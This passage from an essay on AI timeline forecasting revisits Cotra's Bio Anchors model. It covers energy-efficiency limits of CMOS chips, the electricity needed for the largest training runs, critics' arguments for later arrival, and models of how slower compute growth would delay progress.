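If the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude instead, no figure in the last column changes by two points or more. The medium horizon contributes the most, and the evolution anchor, which Sempere and others criticised, contributes only about four points.

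In this reconstruction, the affordable run grows about 13,000-fold between 2050 and 2100. Spending has reached its ceiling by 2050 and then grows only with GDP, a little more than fourfold over the fifty years. Algorithms have almost reached the caps Cotra set, so the remaining factor of about 3,000 has to come from cheaper computing.

The blogger nostalgebraist made this objection in general terms, arguing, according to Astral Codex Ten, that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. Moore's law is the long trend towards more transistors on each chip and, more loosely, towards cheaper computing. If computing keeps getting cheaper, somebody can eventually afford even the amount needed to rerun evolution.

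Alexander replies that this is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. He also thinks AI is on course to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption hardly matters. This is a good defence of the early part of the forecast, but not of the part after 2050, which matters only if AI has not arrived by then and depends mostly on falling prices.

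The forecast changes less if computing prices fall more slowly than if they stop falling. In an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander changed several of Cotra's inputs at once. He assumed that the price of computing would halve every 3.5 years, capped spending at 0.1% of GDP and lowered economic growth to 2%, but he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to only about 2065. The changes affected the far anchors most. The long-horizon anchor had about a 40% chance of coming within reach by 2100, and the evolution anchor would probably remain out of reach this century.

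### How cheap computing can become

At Cotra's 2020 price, a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a millionfold improvement would raise that to 10²³. If electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than data centres have been paying, a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2×10⁷ joules.

10²³ / (7.2×10⁷) ≈ 1.4×10¹⁵ FLOP per joule

At that efficiency, electricity would use up the whole dollar and leave nothing for the chips. An H100 performs about 1.4×10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, a thousandth as many.

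Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more energy-efficient today's CMOS chips could become. Erasing one bit of information must release at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, and a transistor needs ten to a hundred times that to hold its state reliably. They assumed one operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. Each switch also charges a length of wire, and at their central values the wires use more energy than the transistors.

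Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for precision. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. They expect the energy per operation to rise with the square of the number of bits, so the limit is lower for numbers with more bits.

| Number format | Limit, FLOP per joule | Most FLOP a dollar could buy | Improvement on Cotra's 2020 price |
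|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.7×10¹⁵ | 3.4×10²³ | 3.4 million times |
| 8-bit | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 8.5×10²² | 850,000 times |
| 16-bit | 2.9×10¹⁴ | 2.1×10²² | 210,000 times |

These are upper limits because they assume the chips are free. If electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the figure Ho and colleagues used, a dollar would buy half as much computation. A millionfold fall in price is therefore just possible with 4-bit numbers but not quite possible with 8-bit ones. Cotra's starting price was for 16-bit operations, so developers have to get part of the improvement by using less precise numbers.

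Some of the improvement has already happened. In 2022, Cotra estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, about ten times her earlier estimate. One reason for the increase was that large companies pay much less than the rental price she had used. Reaching 10²³ FLOP per dollar would require a further 26,000-fold improvement.

AI chips may reach the limit of their energy efficiency well before 2100. Their efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate it would reach the limit, 200 times the efficiency of the H100, in the early 2040s. The price of computing could keep falling after that as chips got cheaper to make, because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of owning an H100.

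The limit applies only to chips that lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible computing would recover much of that energy, and optical or analogue chips would calculate in other ways. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra bet that optical computing or other new hardware would eventually push prices below her plateau, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues say reversible designs are very challenging to build with today's technology. Engineers would have decades to work on them, but a forecast that depends on their success is much less secure than one based on past prices.

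These limits would make a brain-sized model difficult to train, but people could still run one. At the 16-bit limit, the 10¹⁶ FLOP per second that Cotra assumed would take about 35 watts, not much more than a human brain uses. Training would repeat that computation for millions or billions of years of experience.

### Electricity for the largest anchors

The world generates about 30,000 TWh of electricity a year. An H100 in a working data centre performs about a seventh of its rated operations per joule, because it runs at around 35% of its top speed and the servers and cooling also use power. The table compares H100s doing 8-bit operations, which they do at twice their 16-bit rate, with chips at the 4-bit limit, assuming the same losses for both.

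| Training run | Electricity with H100s | Electricity at the 4-bit limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP | 22% of a year's world output | 0.01% of a year's world output |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 220 years of world output | 14% of a year's world output |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2,200 years | 1.4 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 22,000 years | 14 years |

Better chips would make the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP easy to power, even without algorithmic progress. The algorithmic progress Cotra expected would lower the long-horizon median to 10³⁴ FLOP, but a training run of that size would still need more electricity than any single project has ever used. The same progress would lower the evolution anchor to 10³⁶ FLOP, which is out of reach without a new kind of hardware or an enormous increase in electricity output.

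Bio Anchors does not account for limits on electricity supply because it calculates available compute from a budget and a price. By 2100, its spending cap of 1% of GDP would allow about $3.5 trillion for one run. Spent entirely on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 70,000 TWh, more than twice what the world now generates in a year. Even if generation grew by 2% a year until then, the run would use more than half of a year's supply.

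If instead no training run ever uses more than 5% of today's world electricity output, or 1,500 TWh, the largest possible run at the 4-bit limit, with the same losses, would be about 4×10³³ FLOP. In the reconstruction above, this cap lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to about 63%. The probability that it arrives between 2050 and 2100, which was 31%, falls by about half.

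A much earlier ceiling on compute would lower the forecast far more. If the largest training run never grew beyond 2×10²⁹ FLOP, a size Epoch AI expects to be possible by 2030, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 would be about 25%, and nearly all of that probability would fall before 2050. This result also depends on Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress, which look too low given the threefold annual gains measured since 2020.

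Karnofsky's case for 2100 rests partly on the time available for research. Eighty years is longer than the history of programmable digital computers, and he expected researchers to use that time to find new algorithms and collect better data. A physical limit on chips weakens his argument from abundant computing but has little effect on this one.

### Arguments that AI will take longer

Other critics focus less on physics and more on the number of steps that must all succeed. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a probability of 0.4% for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a person. Impressive AI that costs more than that would not count. They listed the necessary steps in software, hardware, politics and society, including a huge expansion of chip and power production. They estimated the probability of each step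 given that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results.

This method easily gives low answers. With ten steps, an average chance of 58% for each brings the total down to 0.4%. Each estimate also has to account fully for the success of the earlier steps. If somebody had already invented software that could do most jobs cheaply, investors would have a very strong reason to pay for chip factories and power stations, so the chance of that expansion should be much higher than it looks today.

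Even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about 2043, a shortage of factories then would usually delay AI. Their argument would then raise the probability that AI arrives after 2043, unless the same obstacles lasted for the rest of the century.

Trent Kannegieter gave five reasons in 2023 for expecting later dates than Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors predicted:

- Training data may get worse as machine-written text spreads and copyright owners go to court.
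- Language models may lack the common sense and abstract reasoning that safety-critical jobs require.
- Automation may raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, leaving less money to invest in AI.
- Adding researchers may bring smaller returns, because many of them duplicate one another's work.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could halt production at TSMC.

Most of these constraints would delay progress. Kannegieter estimated that an invasion of Taiwan would cause a delay of about 20 months while another company caught up with TSMC. Recovery could take much longer, but the interruption would still be temporary. Kannegieter also estimated that lower returns to extra researchers would move full automation from 2040 to 2045. Another forecaster modeled lower returns with different settings and found a delay of only two or three years.

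The argument about reasoning is different, because a missing ability could hold up progress until researchers found out how to produce it. Kannegieter wrote that there was no empirical evidence that language models could perform any kind of abstraction. The proofs of 2026 have made that claim out of date for mathematics. They are weaker evidence about jobs in which mistakes are dangerous and computers cannot check the work, and Kannegieter's worry about data for specialised skills is also still partly justified.

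### Soon or much later

A more recent view is that transformative AI will arrive either within several years or much later, because today's growth in computing cannot last. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, effective compute has been growing 10.7-fold a year, or about one order of magnitude a year. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the next order of magnitude would take almost six years. If the compute needed for transformative AI could lie anywhere in a wide range, its chance of arriving in any one year would therefore fall sharply after the slowdown.

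These limits are a good reason to put more probability on the next few years than Bio Anchors did, but a weaker reason to dismiss the later decades. Fifty years of growth at 1.5-fold a year would multiply effective compute by about 600 million, the same increase as eight and a half years at the present rate. If eight more orders of magnitude would be enough, AI would still arrive this century, but much later than at the present rate.

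In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-created the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the model behind AI 2027, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading developer by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His probability therefore rises 40 points in five years, then another 40 over more than half a century. Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, expected earlier dates but still left a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

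### Models that include a slowdown

The AI Futures model allows for slower growth in computing and staff as developers run into limits on chips, investment, recruitment and energy. This change moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman programmer about one year later than in the group's earlier model, and counting the computing needed for experiments added about another year. In total, the forecast moved five years, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031. The largest single cause was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman programmer arrived.

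The model has no separate limit on data and in effect assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland moved his own median to a later date partly because he thought this assumption might be too optimistic.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found longer delays. They used METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can finish, known as the time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's computing, the result is a simple rule:

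Growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing

The constant c comes from OpenAI's record since 2018. If computing grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
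| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to computing | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more, because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed. This matters for the later part of the Bio Anchors forecast, since transformative AI may be much further away than a one-month software task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses the same reasoning, noting that distant forecasts are far more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting point. It predicts that limits on computing will slow progress somewhat, and that extra investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss.

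The rule also implies that a permanent cap on computing would nearly cap progress. If computing stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic improvement would fall towards zero too, because researchers could run no more experiments each year than the year before, while new ideas got harder to find.

The evidence for the rule is fairly thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the fit was good but levelled off slightly for the largest models. Their main version also left out research labour. When they included human staff, halving the growth of computing slowed the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, and AI systems that did research could add labour much faster. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded that possibility, so the delays they project apply only if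 AI does not greatly speed up its own development.

### How forecasters have revised their dates

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. Alexander thinks it is probably even earlier now, and says the current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Other forecasters expected later dates. With the superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model, two thirds of the probability for this century falls after 2050, compared with 40% in Bio Anchors. Their own views were more sceptical. According to Hadshar, they gave a 2.75% chance of economic growth above 15% a year by 2100, while the tournament's experts gave 19%. They made these forecasts by October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their forecasts of training costs soon proved much too low.

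Forecast dates also depend heavily on the question asked. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gave a median date of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another. In December 2025, combined forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance by 2030.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues, much as Hobbhahn does, that allowing for uncertainty about prices, spending and algorithmic progress would make Cotra's distribution much wider. Some of the probability would move to earlier years, as has happened with algorithms, and some would move past 2100 to allow for the chance that computing stops getting cheaper around 2040.

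### A worked example of a ceiling in 2030

The effect of a ceiling depends on how much progress comes before it. Suppose the largest run grows from 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026 to 2×10²⁹ at the end of 2030. It then stays at that size if there is a ceiling, and otherwise grows 1.9-fold a year, the combined rate of Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending. The table gives the year in which effective compute, measured with 2020 algorithms, reaches 10³¹ FLOP, the short-horizon median, and 10³⁴ FLOP, which lies between the medians for the genome anchor and the medium horizon.

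| Yearly gain from algorithms | 10³¹, no ceiling | 10³¹, ceiling | 10³⁴, no ceiling | 10³⁴, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold since 2020 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2061 |
| Threefold to mid-2026, then 1.3-fold | 2028 | 2028 | 2034 | 2042 |
| Threefold since 2020 | 2027 | 2027 | 2030 | 2030 |

In the first row, which uses a rate close to Cotra's, the ceiling delays the lower threshold by three years and the higher one by 21. In the last row, the ceiling comes too late to matter. The middle row assumes that algorithmic progress slows abruptly to Cotra's rate this year, but the ceiling delays the higher threshold by only eight years because the past six years of progress still count.

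The first row may be the right one if the gains measured on language models carry over poorly to the skills that transformative AI needs. It also ignores Cotra's caps. If better algorithms could cut the compute needed by at most a factor of 1,000, her limit for the medium horizon, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would match at most 2×10³² FLOP without those savings. With the ceiling in place, no developer would then reach 10³⁴. But if algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, their progress would have to stop almost immediately for that cap to hold.
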